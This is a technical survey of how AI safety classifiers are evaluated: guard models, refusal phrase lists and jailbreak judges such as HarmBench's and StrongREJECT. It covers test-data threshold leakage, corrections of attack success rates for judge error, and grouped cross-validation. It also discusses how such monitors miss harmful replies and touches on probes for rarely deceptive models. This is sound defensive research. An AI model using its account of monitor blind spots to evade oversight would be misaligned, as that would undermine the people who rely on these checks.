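The best threshold of 0.1 for ShieldGemma and LlamaGuard is much lower than this rule gives for any useful guard, so their scores on these prompts must be too low. GuardNet's best thresholds of 0.65 and 0.80 suggest that its scores are too high.

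The result at a threshold of 0.5 is the right one for a developer who installs the guard and keeps that setting, but it is too pessimistic for a developer who can tune the threshold on labelled examples from their own product. Although the peak near 0.1 was found by searching the test data, the benchmark has thousands of prompts, and a shift from 0.5 to 0.1 in two models is too large to be luck.

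ShieldGemma 9B is one of the models for which using the best threshold instead of 0.5 makes a clear difference, at least on these prompts. The table in *ShieldGemma* may therefore have given it a considerable advantage by reporting its optimal F1 next to a rival's ordinary F1.

Reporting results across the range of thresholds helps readers with either use. *SelfGuard* (2026), which evaluates a detector of jailbreaks in text and images, reports AUROC and AUPRC, which need no threshold, and adds a table of F1, precision and recall at several thresholds. Developers can look up the threshold they intend to use. F1 is highest around 0.45 and stays high from 0.35 to 0.45, so searching that range for the best threshold on the test data could raise the reported F1 only slightly.

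### How common tuning on test data is

The evaluations differ in which data set the threshold and in the direction of the resulting error.

| Evaluation | Data that set the threshold | Data reported | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ShieldGemma* | Test labels, where models give probabilities | The same | Favours ShieldGemma over label-only rivals |
| *ShieldGemma 2* | Apparently test labels, for two of four models | The same | Favours those two; worth 0.8% of F1 to ShieldGemma 2 |
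| Neves and colleagues | 50 examples; then 200 others | The same in each case | Overstates F1 |
| Kezins and colleagues | 200 examples | The same | Overstates recall |
| Goehausen and Sousa, headline | Held-out folds or inner validation data | Held-out folds | At most a slight overstatement |
| Goehausen and Sousa, matched | Rows of each benchmark | The same | Overstates F1 |
| Chen and colleagues | Test records; then a development set | Test records | Too small to detect |
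| Kramár and colleagues, probes | Validation data of a different kind | Nine test sets | May understate performance |
| Kramár and colleagues, cascades | Apparently test data | The same | Favours cascades |

Most of these teams tuned at least one reported threshold on test data, but the group is not a random sample. Papers that describe their thresholds in detail are easier to examine, and several of these teams disclosed the problem themselves.

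No audit appears to have counted how often papers on safety classifiers tune thresholds on test data. The closest is *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of research on the security of language models and on their use in security work. Its reviewers found data leakage present in more than 20% of the papers, and likely present, without explicit evidence, in more than 20% as well. They treat leakage as one category, so these figures don't show how often thresholds were tuned on test data. That rate can't be estimated from Arp and colleagues' mixed sample of computer security papers either.

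An audit would probably need to examine code as well as papers. Goehausen and Sousa describe how they set their headline threshold in two ways, and Kramár and colleagues do the same for their cascades, so even a careful reader couldn't tell with confidence how either team set its thresholds.

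## Refusal detectors and red-team scoring

When researchers use a classifier to count refusals or successful attacks, its errors affect the safety results of every system they test with it, whereas a guard model's errors lower its own results.

Researchers usually check a refusal detector or judge model against human labels on a sample of replies and publish the rate of agreement. If they also used those labels to choose the detector's phrases, the wording and examples in the judge's prompt, or the cut-off for a successful attack, the published rate overstates agreement on new replies, just as an F1 score overstates performance when its threshold was chosen on the test set.

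### Phrase lists

*No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) counts a reply as a refusal if it begins with one of about twenty phrases, such as "sorry", "i cannot" or "it is not ethical". *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) searched for three phrases, including "I can't", but its pattern at first missed replies with a curly apostrophe. The researchers corrected the pattern and checked some of the matches by hand. Checking matches can find replies wrongly counted as refusals, but not refusals that the pattern still misses.

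*Measuring What Matters* (2025), a guide to testing AI applications, describes phrase lists as tailored to the application's behaviour. This is sensible if the replies used to tailor the list are different from those used for the reported result. Suppose a researcher reads 200 refusals in the test data and adds phrases until the list catches all of them, so that recall on those refusals is 100%. If 30 of them each have a wording that appears in no other refusal, a list built from the other 199 would miss any one of those 30. Recall on new refusals is therefore likely to be nearer 85%.

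The accuracy of phrase lists varies widely between datasets. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), phrase matching agreed with human labels on 90.0% of replies to XSTest, a test of excessive refusal, and WildGuard agreed on 96.3%. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), which covers requests from people defending computer systems, phrase matching agreed on only 80.0% and counted too many refusals. *CompOrca* (2026) reports that, on a large dataset for training chatbots, two published lists found only 4.1% and 5.4% of the replies that people had labelled noncompliant, while WildGuard found 94.1%. By contrast, *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) reports only four false positives in an audit of 4,500 outputs, using a keyword list that the team had compiled for its own experiment.

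When the prompts are harmful, a missed refusal usually counts as a successful attack, which makes the system look less safe. An answer mislabeled as a refusal makes it look safer. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) combines a phrase list with a judge model, and people who reviewed 500 responses labeled as refusals found a real answer in 136 of them (27.2%). Such errors don't cancel when researchers compare systems, because each system refuses in its own way. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), phrase-matching errors differed so much between models that the team considered one comparison uninterpretable for two of them.

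### Tuning a judge on the labels that check it

*HarmBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark of harmful requests and a classifier for judging whether an attack succeeded. The team had people label about 600 replies, then tuned GPT-4's instructions so that its verdicts would agree with the majority labels. They trained a smaller model, Llama 2 13B, to reproduce GPT-4's verdicts on other replies. They repeated this 15 times, each time adding the cases where the two models disagreed, and watched accuracy on the labelled replies rise.

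The published agreement of 93.2% comes from those same replies. GPT-4 with instructions from an earlier paper matched the human labels on 88.4% of them, and a list of refusal phrases matched on 69.9%. Only HarmBench's own instructions had been tuned on these labels. They also contained the criteria that the human labellers followed, which gave the classifier a legitimate advantage over judges built for other definitions.

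A rough calculation puts a limit on how much of the 93.2% could be luck. Suppose a developer tries ten prompts, each with a true agreement of 90% and with independent errors, and keeps the best. The best prompt's measured agreement averages 94.3% with 100 labelled replies and about 91.8% with 600. Real prompts' errors overlap, so the inflation should be smaller for the same number of tries. HarmBench's figure is therefore probably inflated by no more than one or two percentage points, far too little to explain its lead over phrase matching. HarmBench also guards against a different kind of overfitting by supplying a second classifier, so that attack developers don't optimise against the one used for the final test.

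Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, separated development from checking more clearly. Their judge decides whether the reply is a refusal and rates how specific and convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}.$$

The team chose these two ratings from ten candidates by fitting a lasso to their own scores for replies to 15 prompts. They weighted the two equally because fitted weights depended heavily on which prompts and attacks were in the sample. For the check, they paid five people to grade 1,361 replies from other models to 60 prompts, covering 17 kinds of attack, and took the median grade. It isn't clear whether the 15 prompts were among the 60, but choosing only two ratings and weighting them equally leaves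 little room for overfitting.

On a scale from 0 to 1, this judge's average error was 0.077. Phrase matching had an average error of 0.580 and overstated harm by 0.484. It also tended to rank attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo in the wrong order, with a rank correlation of −0.39 with human grades. HarmBench's classifier had an average error of 0.090 and almost no bias. This result is better evidence for the classifier than the 93.2% that HarmBench reported, because the classifier was built without Souly and colleagues' labels.

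Researchers still need a cut-off to turn the score into a success rate. A reply with the middle rating for both qualities scores exactly 0.5, so it counts as a success under "at least 0.5" and as a failure under "above 0.5". An evaluator who tries both rules and keeps the one that agrees better with human labels has fitted the cut-off to those labels.

Choosing a judge by its results on the reported data can also overstate its performance. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares several judges with the majority vote of three experts and selects Llama Guard because it has the lowest false positive rate. That rate is probably slightly lower than it would be on new data, because it was also used to select Llama Guard. But the comparison still gives a good reason to reject phrase matching, which wrongly counted 23% of the unsuccessful attacks as successes.

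### How judges perform on other replies

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, ran four judges on 596 human-labelled replies from HarmBench's validation set. The counts below match Gao's percentages. The attack success rate is the share of replies that a judge, or the majority of human labellers, calls harmful.

| Judge | Harmful replies flagged | Harmless replies flagged | Attack success rate |
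|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 263 of 270 | 52 of 326 | 52.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 175 of 270 | 41 of 326 | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47 of 270 | 3 of 326 | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16 of 270 | 2 of 326 | 3.0% |
| Human majority | 270 of 270 | 0 of 326 | 45.3% |

The success rate for the same replies ranges from 3% to 53%. The comparison favours HarmBench's classifier because its developers tuned it on this validation set, whereas Gao gave three small general models a short, untuned prompt. Larger models with better prompts might do much better.

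HarmBench's classifier caught 97% of the harmful replies here, but a much smaller share in *Escaping Alignment* (2026), a study of an attack that sends thousands of random variations of a prompt. The team labelled 500 of four million replies from a small Qwen model, leaving out 37 they were unsure about. After weighting the sample to represent all the replies, they estimated that 79% of the replies HarmBench's classifier flagged were harmful, compared with 14% of those flagged by a judge called Granite. Of the harmful replies that at least one of the two flagged, HarmBench's classifier caught 30% and Granite 85%. Both must have caught a smaller share of all harmful replies, because the team also found 3 harmful replies among 96 that neither had flagged.

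*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the most pessimistic results, from 6,642 human-labelled replies by four models. On a sample split equally between harmful and harmless replies, where guessing would be right half the time, HarmBench's classifier was right on as few as 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to direct requests and as many as 58% of Gemma 27B's. The other three judges were also often close to chance.

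These results come from a difficult subset, because the team labelled only replies that StrongREJECT's fine-tuned judge had scored above 0.5. This removed most of the plain refusals that other judges would have classified correctly, so accuracy on all replies would be much higher. The filter also gives a direct estimate of StrongREJECT's precision. By the paper's counts, people considered 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies harmful, or 22%. The paper prints 78% beside that count, apparently by swapping two percentages, since it also reports that the number of replies falls from the most harmless grade to the most harmful.

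A judge can also be more accurate on one system's replies than on another's. In *MultiBreak* (2026), Llama Guard agreed with people on 93% of replies from Llama 3.1 8B and 77% from DeepSeek-7B. After correcting for chance agreement, the gap widens to 0.83 versus 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement. When researchers have no human labels, they sometimes compare several judges instead. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026), three judges agreed at only about 0.3 on a similar scale. Their disagreement shows that some of the verdicts are wrong, but not which ones.

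### Three usable replies out of 40

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) read 40 replies that HarmBench's classifier had marked as harmful and found that only three met a stricter test of actionable harm. If the 40 were a random sample, an estimated 7.5% of flagged replies would meet the stricter test, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 20%. An attack success rate of 40% would then fall to about 3% under that test, not counting any replies that meet it but that the classifier missed.

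The other 37 verdicts are not necessarily errors. HarmBench counts a reply as a success if the model clearly tries to do what the request asks, even if the code it writes doesn't work. This is meant to separate a model's willingness to help from its ability. The definition is right for a developer who wants to know whether refusal training worked, but it is a poor measure of how much an attacker would gain.

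To find out why agreement with human labels has fallen, an evaluator has to change one thing at a time.

| Replies | Definition of harm | What a fall in agreement measures |
|---|---|---|
| New, from the same source | Unchanged | Optimism from tuning on the old labels |
| New, from other attacks or models | Unchanged | Distribution shift, plus any optimism |
| Unchanged | Stricter | Disagreement about the definition |

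The 3-of-40 result mostly belongs in the last row, though some of the 37 replies may also fail HarmBench's own definition. Refitting the judge on separate data would not change its definition of harm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* is closer to the second row, because its labellers also marked inaccurate instructions as harmful if the model was trying to comply. None of these studies makes the comparison in the first row, so the effect of leakage on HarmBench's 93.2% remains unmeasured.

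### From the judge's errors to the attack success rate

Suppose that a share $\theta$ of replies is truly harmful. The judge flags a share TPR of those and a share FPR of the rest, so the observed rate is

$$p = \text{TPR}\,\theta + \text{FPR}\,(1 - \theta).$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening in 1978, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for judge models:

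$$\theta = \frac{p - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

If a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% flags 12% of replies, the estimated true rate is (0.12 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 8.2%. If the 5% was measured on the labels used to tune the judge, and the FPR on new replies is really 8%, the estimate should be 0.04/0.82, or 4.9%. The optimistic FPR therefore makes the system look less safe than it is, while an optimistic TPR makes it look safer. If the TPR on new replies is 70% instead of 90%, with an FPR of 5%, the true rate is 10.8% rather than the published 8.2%.

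Uncorrected rates can also err in either direction. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the observed rate is too high when the true rate is below

$$\frac{\text{FPR}}{\text{FPR} + (1 - \text{TPR})}$$

and too low when it is above. For a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, the dividing line is one third. False alarms dominate when few attacks succeed, and misses dominate when many do. The same judge also understates the benefit of a good defence. If a defence cuts the true success rate from 30% to 5%, the observed rate falls only from 30.5% to 9.3%.

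Gao suggests a simpler correction, multiplying the observed rate by the judge's precision. This removes false positives, but precision depends on the share of replies that are harmful. HarmBench's classifier had a precision of 83.5% in Gao's sample, where 45% of replies were harmful. If only 5% of replies were harmful, the same TPR and FPR would give an observed rate of 20%. Multiplying by 0.835 would reduce that to 16.7%, while the formula above would give the correct 5%. Gao's correction is safe to use only if people have measured precision by labelling a sample of the flagged replies from the attack being reported.

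*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that attacks can be ranked in the wrong order if the judge's error rates differ between them. Suppose attack A truly succeeds 20% of the time and attack B 15%. If the judge's TPR and FPR are 80% and 2% on replies to A, but 95% and 8% on replies to B, the measured success rates are about 18% for A and 21% for B.

False positives also accumulate when an attack makes many attempts and a single flagged reply counts as success. With an FPR of $f$ and independent errors, the chance of at least one false success in $K$ attempts is $1 - (1 - f)^K$. At an FPR of 1%, that chance is 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 400. A judge probably repeats its mistakes on similar replies, so the real figures should be lower. Still, in one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the most attempts had the highest success rate before a correction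 for precision and the lowest after it.

### Including the judge's uncertainty in the interval

A confidence interval that treats the judge's error rates as known is too narrow, because they come from a limited number of human labels. Lee and colleagues add that uncertainty. If the judge has scored $n$ replies, and people have separately labelled $m_0$ harmless and $m_1$ harmful replies, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

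$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1}}{(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2}.$$

The first term covers sampling variation in the replies the judge scored, and the other two cover sampling variation in the estimates of FPR and TPR. In the example with an estimate of 8.2%, suppose the judge scored 1,000 replies and people labelled 100 of each kind. Treating the error rates as known gives a 95% interval from 5.9% to 10.6%. Including their uncertainty widens it to between 3.0% and 13.5%. Lee and colleagues' full method also makes small adjustments for limited samples. In their simulations, the method's interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time, whereas an interval around the uncorrected rate almost never did, except when the true rate was near a few values.

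Most of the variance in this example comes from the FPR, because most replies are harmless. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the human labels would assign about 168 to harmless replies and 32 to harmful ones, which narrows the interval from ±5.2 points to ±4.4. Having people label 200 randomly chosen replies and ignoring the judge would give about ±3.8, so the judge helps here only if the evaluator can use the same human labels for several tests. Lee and colleagues similarly found on real data that none of seven judges beat human labels alone on a benchmark of chatbot preferences.

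Other methods account for the same uncertainty differently. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, draws new values for the judge's two error rates and new samples of papers 10,000 times, applies the correction each time, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. For a pass-or-fail test, *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the pass limit instead of the measured failure rate. If the true failure rate must stay below 10%, a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% should flag fewer than 13.5% of replies, and the limit is lowered further to allow for sampling error.

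None of these methods can make up for a very weak judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when TPR and FPR are close. For Qwen2.5-3B in Gao's test, the difference is only 0.053, so the formula magnifies any error in the observed rate about 19 times. It can also return a negative rate when the judge flags a smaller share of replies than its FPR. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes an alternative that adjusts the judge's average by its mean error on human-labelled replies. But Lee and colleagues show that corrections of this kind can become biased if the share of harmful replies differs between the labelled sample and the test set.

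The Rogan–Gladen correction works even if the share of harmful replies differs between the two samples, but the judge's TPR and FPR must be the same in both. The intervals account for chance variation in the labelled sample, but not for a change in the error rates or optimism left over from tuning. Borrowing these rates from another study is risky. HarmBench's classifier caught nearly all the harmful replies in Gao's sample but fewer than a third of the flagged ones in *Escaping Alignment*. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of an assigned task, measured its judge's errors in a pilot audit. It cautiously kept the uncorrected rate as the main result and reported the corrected one as a sensitivity analysis.

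## Refitting every step inside each fold

Cross-validation prevents test-data leakage only if the evaluator refits every fitted step in each fold, using only that fold's training data. This procedure, called guarded re-estimation, suits a developer who has too few labelled examples to set some aside permanently. For a finished classifier, a separate calibration set is simpler and gives a stronger guarantee.

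### The procedure

According to Korkmaz and colleagues, their package fastml splits the data in each fold into a training part and a held-out part, and fits the preprocessing on the training part. It applies that preprocessing unchanged to both parts, trains the model on the training part, and scores it on the held-out part. Nothing fitted in one fold carries over to the next.

A safety classifier also needs a threshold. Choosing it on the held-out part would leak information from the test data, and scores on training examples don't reliably predict scores on new ones. A second split inside each fold avoids both problems by reserving some of the remaining data for choosing the threshold.

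```
divide the data into K folds, keeping related prompts together
for each fold:
    held_out = this fold
    split the other folds into train and calibration,
        again keeping related prompts together
    prep      = fit preprocessing on train
    model     = fit classifier on prep(train)
    threshold = choose from model scores on prep(calibration)
    flag the prompts in prep(held_out) that score above threshold
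    count the harmful and harmless prompts flagged
add up the counts and report TPR and FPR
```

The preprocessing must not use the calibration prompts, because their scores stand in for the scores of new prompts.

Suppose a developer has 5,000 harmless and 500 harmful prompts split into five folds. Holding out the first fold leaves 4,000 harmless and 400 harmful prompts, of which 3,000 and 300 go to training and the rest to calibration. One input is prompt length. The training prompts have a mean length of 60 words and a standard deviation of 40, so a held-out prompt of 180 words has a scaled length of (180 − 60)/40 = 3, regardless of how long the other held-out prompts are. If a prompt's length is missing, the developer fills in the training mean of 60 words.

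The developer wants an FPR of at most 1%. With 1,000 harmless calibration prompts, the conformal rule allows nine false positives, so the threshold is the tenth-highest harmless score, say 0.83. In the held-out fold, this threshold flags 14 of 1,000 harmless prompts and 71 of 100 harmful ones. An evaluator who chose the threshold on the held-out fold would have raised it until only ten harmless prompts scored above it, and would have reported an FPR of exactly 1%.

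| Fold held out | Threshold | Harmless flagged, of 1,000 | Harmful flagged, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 14 | 71 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 8 | 66 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 11 | 70 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 6 | 64 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 12 | 69 |
| Total | – | 51 of 5,000 (1.02%) | 340 of 500 (68%) |

The totals add up decisions made at five different thresholds. Pooling the scores and searching them for a single threshold would again let the held-out labels influence which threshold is chosen.

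If the model is frozen and the developer fits only the threshold, the inner split is unnecessary. The developer can choose the threshold on four folds and test it on the fifth, which adds almost no compute because each prompt needs scoring only once.

Manual steps are harder to repeat in each fold. A researcher who has written a phrase list after reading every refusal in the data can't forget the held-out refusals and write a new list for each fold. The same is true of someone who has reworded a judge's instructions. For these steps, the researcher has to set the test replies aside before starting.

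### Keeping related prompts together

Random folds are suitable only when the prompts are unrelated. Suppose 1,000 prompts come from 50 templates, 20 from each. In random five-fold cross-validation, a held-out prompt has on average about 15 prompts from its own template among the other four folds. The classifier may recognise the template, and the result is then a poor measure of performance on prompts from new templates. Assigning whole templates to folds, ten to each, avoids this. Paraphrases of the same request also belong in the same fold, as do turns of the same conversation.

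The inner split needs the same grouping, or the calibration scores will resemble training scores. The confidence intervals need it too. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a study of guardrails for AI agents based on text similarity, counts false alarms on 192 legitimate replies from 24 request templates. Its bootstrap resamples whole templates because eight replies to one template are likely to succeed or fail together.

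Prompts can be related by both attack method and request. If a benchmark applies ten attack methods to each of 100 requests, holding out one method still leaves all 100 requests in training. To test on a new method and new requests, an evaluator could hold out one method and 20 requests. That gives 20 test prompts and 720 training prompts. The evaluator has to drop the other 260 because they share either the method or a request with the test prompts.

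The right grouping depends on the claim. Holding out templates estimates performance on new prompts from familiar attack methods. A developer who claims that a guard will stop new kinds of attack has to hold out a whole attack method, or a whole family if several methods are variants of one idea. Whole sources of harmless prompts also need to be held out, because a classifier can learn to recognise where those prompts came from.

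Korkmaz (2026) measured the effect of grouping in *bioLeak*, a paper about a second R package for guarded evaluation. The test used gene data from 2,015 ovarian cancer samples in 14 studies to predict three-year survival. With the same learner, AUROC was 0.717 with random folds and 0.682 with each study held out in turn. The models in the random folds trained on less data, 80% of the samples against about 93% on average, so a lack of training data can't explain the drop. The drop was larger when Fomin held out whole datasets to test malicious-prompt classifiers.

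Even the 0.682 may be too high, because the package found 21,435 pairs of nearly identical samples with one in training and the other in the held-out study. As Korkmaz argues, holding out whole studies keeps copies within a study on the same side of the split, but these pairs span two studies. Some may be similar patients rather than copies, since the count depends on the chosen similarity cut-off.

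### A detector tested on unseen attack methods

In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) hold out a whole attack method and set the threshold without it. Their detector, Persist-3, monitors a stream of attack prompts and raises an alarm when the recent ones don't match any known method.

For each known method, Persist-3 measures how far a prompt's internal representation in the attacked model lies from that method's typical prompts. It converts the distance into a p-value, roughly the share of the method's calibration prompts that lie at least as far away. It then averages $-\log p$ over the last ten prompts and takes the smallest average among the known methods. It raises an alarm only if this smallest average stays at or above the threshold for three prompts in a row. When a stream comes from a known method, its average for that method should be about 1.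 One of the thresholds the team selected is 2.386, which corresponds to a typical p-value of about 0.09.

The study covers eleven attack methods and four language models. In each of 330 configurations, the team holds out one method and fits everything on the others, including the reduction of the representations to at most 32 dimensions. In the main comparison, the team chooses the threshold without using the held-out method. It takes the most sensitive threshold that raises an alarm on at most 1% of validation streams from a single known method and at most 5% of streams that switch between two known methods.

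Persist-3 detected the unseen method in 45.8% of streams, with a 95% interval from 33.5% to 62.7%. A second detector, which accumulates evidence over the whole stream, detected it in 64.8% under the same limits. Neither raised a false alarm on any of 1,835 streams from a single known method.

The interval is wide because the 330 configurations contain only eleven attack methods, and the bootstrap rightly resamples methods. Detection also depended almost entirely on how much the unseen method differed from the nearest known one (correlation of 0.98 across the eleven methods), so the average would change if the benchmark contained more unusual attacks or more variants of familiar ones.

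Qian and colleagues call the alarm rate on known-method streams a false positive rate, but these streams consist of attack prompts. The test includes no ordinary users, so the figure of 0 in 1,835 is no evidence about how often they would trigger alarms.

### A handful of harmful examples

Refitting every step inside each fold requires harmful examples for training and testing, and often some for calibration. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) studied probes trained with as few as one positive example, because a deceptive AI system might misbehave only rarely. They tested the probes on spam emails and dishonest answers, and reported AUROC and recall at a 1% FPR on a balanced test set.

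With one to ten positive examples, using all the available negatives instead of an equal number raised recall by 9.3 percentage points on spam and 3.4 on dishonesty. These are averages over the five types of probe with the highest AUROC. On text messages, a different source of spam, the same change lowered recall by 3.1 points.

The main results use no validation data, because the team wanted to simulate a developer who can't spare any positives. An appendix adds plots of recall at 1% FPR for which the team used cross-validation to choose one setting, the strength of the penalty on the probe's weights. The folds come from a separate, balanced pool of labelled examples that the paper leaves out of its count of positives, so a probe plotted at three positives has benefited from more than three. The plots show how well such probes can do with good settings, but they don't show that cross-validation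 works with three positives. The threshold for 1% FPR also appears to come from the negatives in the test set.

A developer in this position could set the threshold properly because negatives are plentiful. As derived below, 299 negatives are enough for 95% confidence that the FPR is at most 1%. Setting aside 299 would leave 1,451 of the spam experiment's 1,750 training negatives, but only 41 of the honesty experiment's 340.

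Recall is harder to measure. If the true recall is $r$, the chance of catching all of $m$ independent positives is $r^m$. Setting $r^m$ to 5% gives a 95% lower confidence limit on recall of $0.05^{1/m}$. A probe that catches three out of three positives could therefore have a recall as low as 37%, and one that catches ten out of ten could have a recall as low as 74%. Cross-validation uses every positive once as a test case, but with only three positives the lower limit still can't exceed 37%.

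Tyagi and Heimersheim also used a language model to write extra positive examples, and doubling the number of positives this way raised recall by about ten points. In cross-validation, this generation would be a fitted step, because the model is given all the real positives when it writes new ones. The evaluator would have to generate a new batch in every fold, using only the training positives.

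### What the average estimates

The 68% recall and 1.02% FPR in the worked example are averages over five classifiers, each with its own threshold. The developer will probably deploy none of these, and will train a final classifier on all the data and choose a new threshold for it. The averages estimate how well the procedure works on datasets of this size, which is what matters when comparing two ways of building a guard. They may slightly understate the final classifier's performance, since it has more training data.

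They are a weaker guide to the FPR of the threshold used in the product. With 1,000 harmless calibration prompts, the true FPR varies from one threshold to the next with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. Using more folds would make the estimate of the average more precise but would not reduce that variation. The thresholds can also differ widely, as Gate AI's did, and averaging them produces a threshold that no fold has tested.

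bioLeak's tuning function shows the same gap between the tested models and the final one. It chooses settings in inner folds, tests them in outer folds, and can then fit a final model on all the data using the median of the chosen settings. In an example with almost no signal, the three outer folds chose penalties of 0.928, 0.838 and 0.003. The median is 0.838, which only one of the three folds tested. The outer folds' average AUROC of 0.45 is a fair description of the tuning procedure, but nobody has measured the final model.

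### A calibration set for a finished classifier

Once a classifier is finished, its developer can freeze everything except the threshold and set that using harmless examples not used to build the classifier. The simplest choice is the highest score among those examples, so that the classifier flags only inputs that score above it.

To see how many examples this takes, let $\alpha$ be the highest acceptable FPR, and let $t$ be the score that exactly a share $\alpha$ of all harmless inputs exceed. The chosen threshold has an FPR above $\alpha$ only if it lies below $t$, which requires all $n$ calibration scores to lie below $t$. Each does so with probability $1 - \alpha$. If the examples are independent, the chance that all of them do is $(1-\alpha)^n$. For 95% confidence, this must be at most 0.05, so

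$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

The developer needs 59 harmless examples for an FPR of at most 5%, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%. For a small FPR limit $\alpha$, the number needed is close to $3/\alpha$. The same numbers apply when the developer checks a threshold that is already fixed. If it flags none of 299 new harmless examples, its FPR is at most 1% with 95% confidence.

The confidence level is over random draws of the calibration set, so if many developers followed this rule, at most 5% would end up with an FPR above the limit. *Towards Computational Provenance* (2026), which describes a detector of signals embedded in generated text, uses the same kind of threshold but states a weaker guarantee, which holds only on average over calibration sets. Its threshold is the highest of 512 calibration scores, and a new score exceeds it with probability at most 1/513, or 0.19%. For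 a single calibration set, the formula above gives a 95% limit of 0.58%.

That paper also handles related outputs sensibly. Its 16,384 calibration outputs fall into 512 groups, and the team kept only the highest score from each. A developer whose harmless prompts come from templates could likewise keep the highest score from each template, and count templates rather than prompts towards the 299. The guarantee would then cover the highest score among a new template's prompts.

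A general-purpose bound can require far more data. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) proposes one for a threshold that a share $q$ of $m$ safe calibration examples exceed. With probability $1-\delta$, the FPR is at most

$$q + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

With the threshold at the highest score, $q$ is 0, and a 1% limit at 95% confidence requires 18,445 examples instead of 299. The bound is looser because it holds for every possible threshold at once. According to the paper, limiting false positives also doesn't limit the share of harmful inputs that the detector misses. The developer still needs harmful test examples to measure recall, and can use all of them because none were used to set the threshold.

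If the developer sets the threshold at the highest score among prompts labelled harmless, a single mislabelled harmful prompt may well push it so high that the classifier catches very little. With more examples, the developer can allow a few false positives and depend less on any one label.

### Neyman-Pearson classification

Neyman-Pearson classification minimises one kind of error while keeping the other below a limit with high probability. For a guard, that usually means the highest recall subject to a cap on the FPR. Tong and colleagues give an algorithm that works with any model that returns a score. It sets aside half of the harmless examples, trains the model on the other half and all the harmful ones, and scores the half it set aside. It then allows the largest number of false positives, $k$, for which

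$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j}\, \alpha^{j} (1-\alpha)^{n-j} \le \delta.$$

The sum is the chance that at most $k$ of $n$ harmless examples score above $t$, the threshold with an FPR of exactly $\alpha$. When $k$ is 0, the sum is $(1-\alpha)^n$, so the previous rule is a special case. For an FPR limit of 1%, the table compares this rule at 95% confidence with the conformal rule, which controls only the average FPR.

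| Harmless calibration examples | Allowed above threshold, average rule | Allowed above threshold, 95% confidence | Expected FPR under the 95% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | No valid threshold | – |
| 299 | 2 | 0 | 0.33% |
| 1,000 | 9 | 4 | 0.50% |
| 10,000 | 99 | 83 | 0.84% |

The extra confidence lowers recall. In Tong and colleagues' simulated example, recall is 37% at a true FPR of 1% and 28% at 0.5%, so a developer with 1,000 harmless examples would lose about nine points. With 10,000 examples, the loss is only two or three points. But at least 95% of the thresholds in their simulation met the limit, up from about half.

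The minimum sample size applies only to the examples set aside for the threshold. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes that the guarantee doesn't require a training set of any particular size. A small training set lowers recall but doesn't affect the limit on the FPR.

The software defaults are worth checking before relying on the guarantee. Tong and colleagues default to a 5% error limit and a 5% chance of exceeding it. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists 10% for both. Those settings require only 22 examples, but they would be far too lax for a guard that screens millions of harmless prompts.

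The method can also limit the share of harmful cases that a classifier misses. Tong and colleagues used it this way to forecast mass killings by states, where only 60 of 6,365 observations preceded one. Setting aside half of those 60 for the threshold gives 30 examples, and the lowest limit they can support at 90% confidence is $1 - 0.1^{1/30}$, or 7.4%. To promise with 95% confidence that at most 1% of harmful prompts get through, a guard developer needs 299 independent harmful prompts just to set the threshold.

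Some published thresholds are set on separate calibration data but leave less margin than they seem to. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* fixed its rule before collecting data and allowed at most three alerts among 192 legitimate replies, for an observed FPR below 2%. If the replies were independent and the threshold sat at the fourth-highest score, the chance that the true FPR exceeds 2% would be 46%. For 95% confidence that the true FPR is at most 2%, the rule would have to allow no alerts. The paper claims its rate only for the calibration replies, and it reports false positives on separate test replies, so readers can check how the threshold performed there.

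*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) compared thresholds from an ordinary validation set with thresholds from a separate set of 2,000 legitimate emails. The task was phishing and spam detection, with a target false positive rate of 1%. The conformal rule flags an email if at most 19 of the 2,000 legitimate emails score at least as high.

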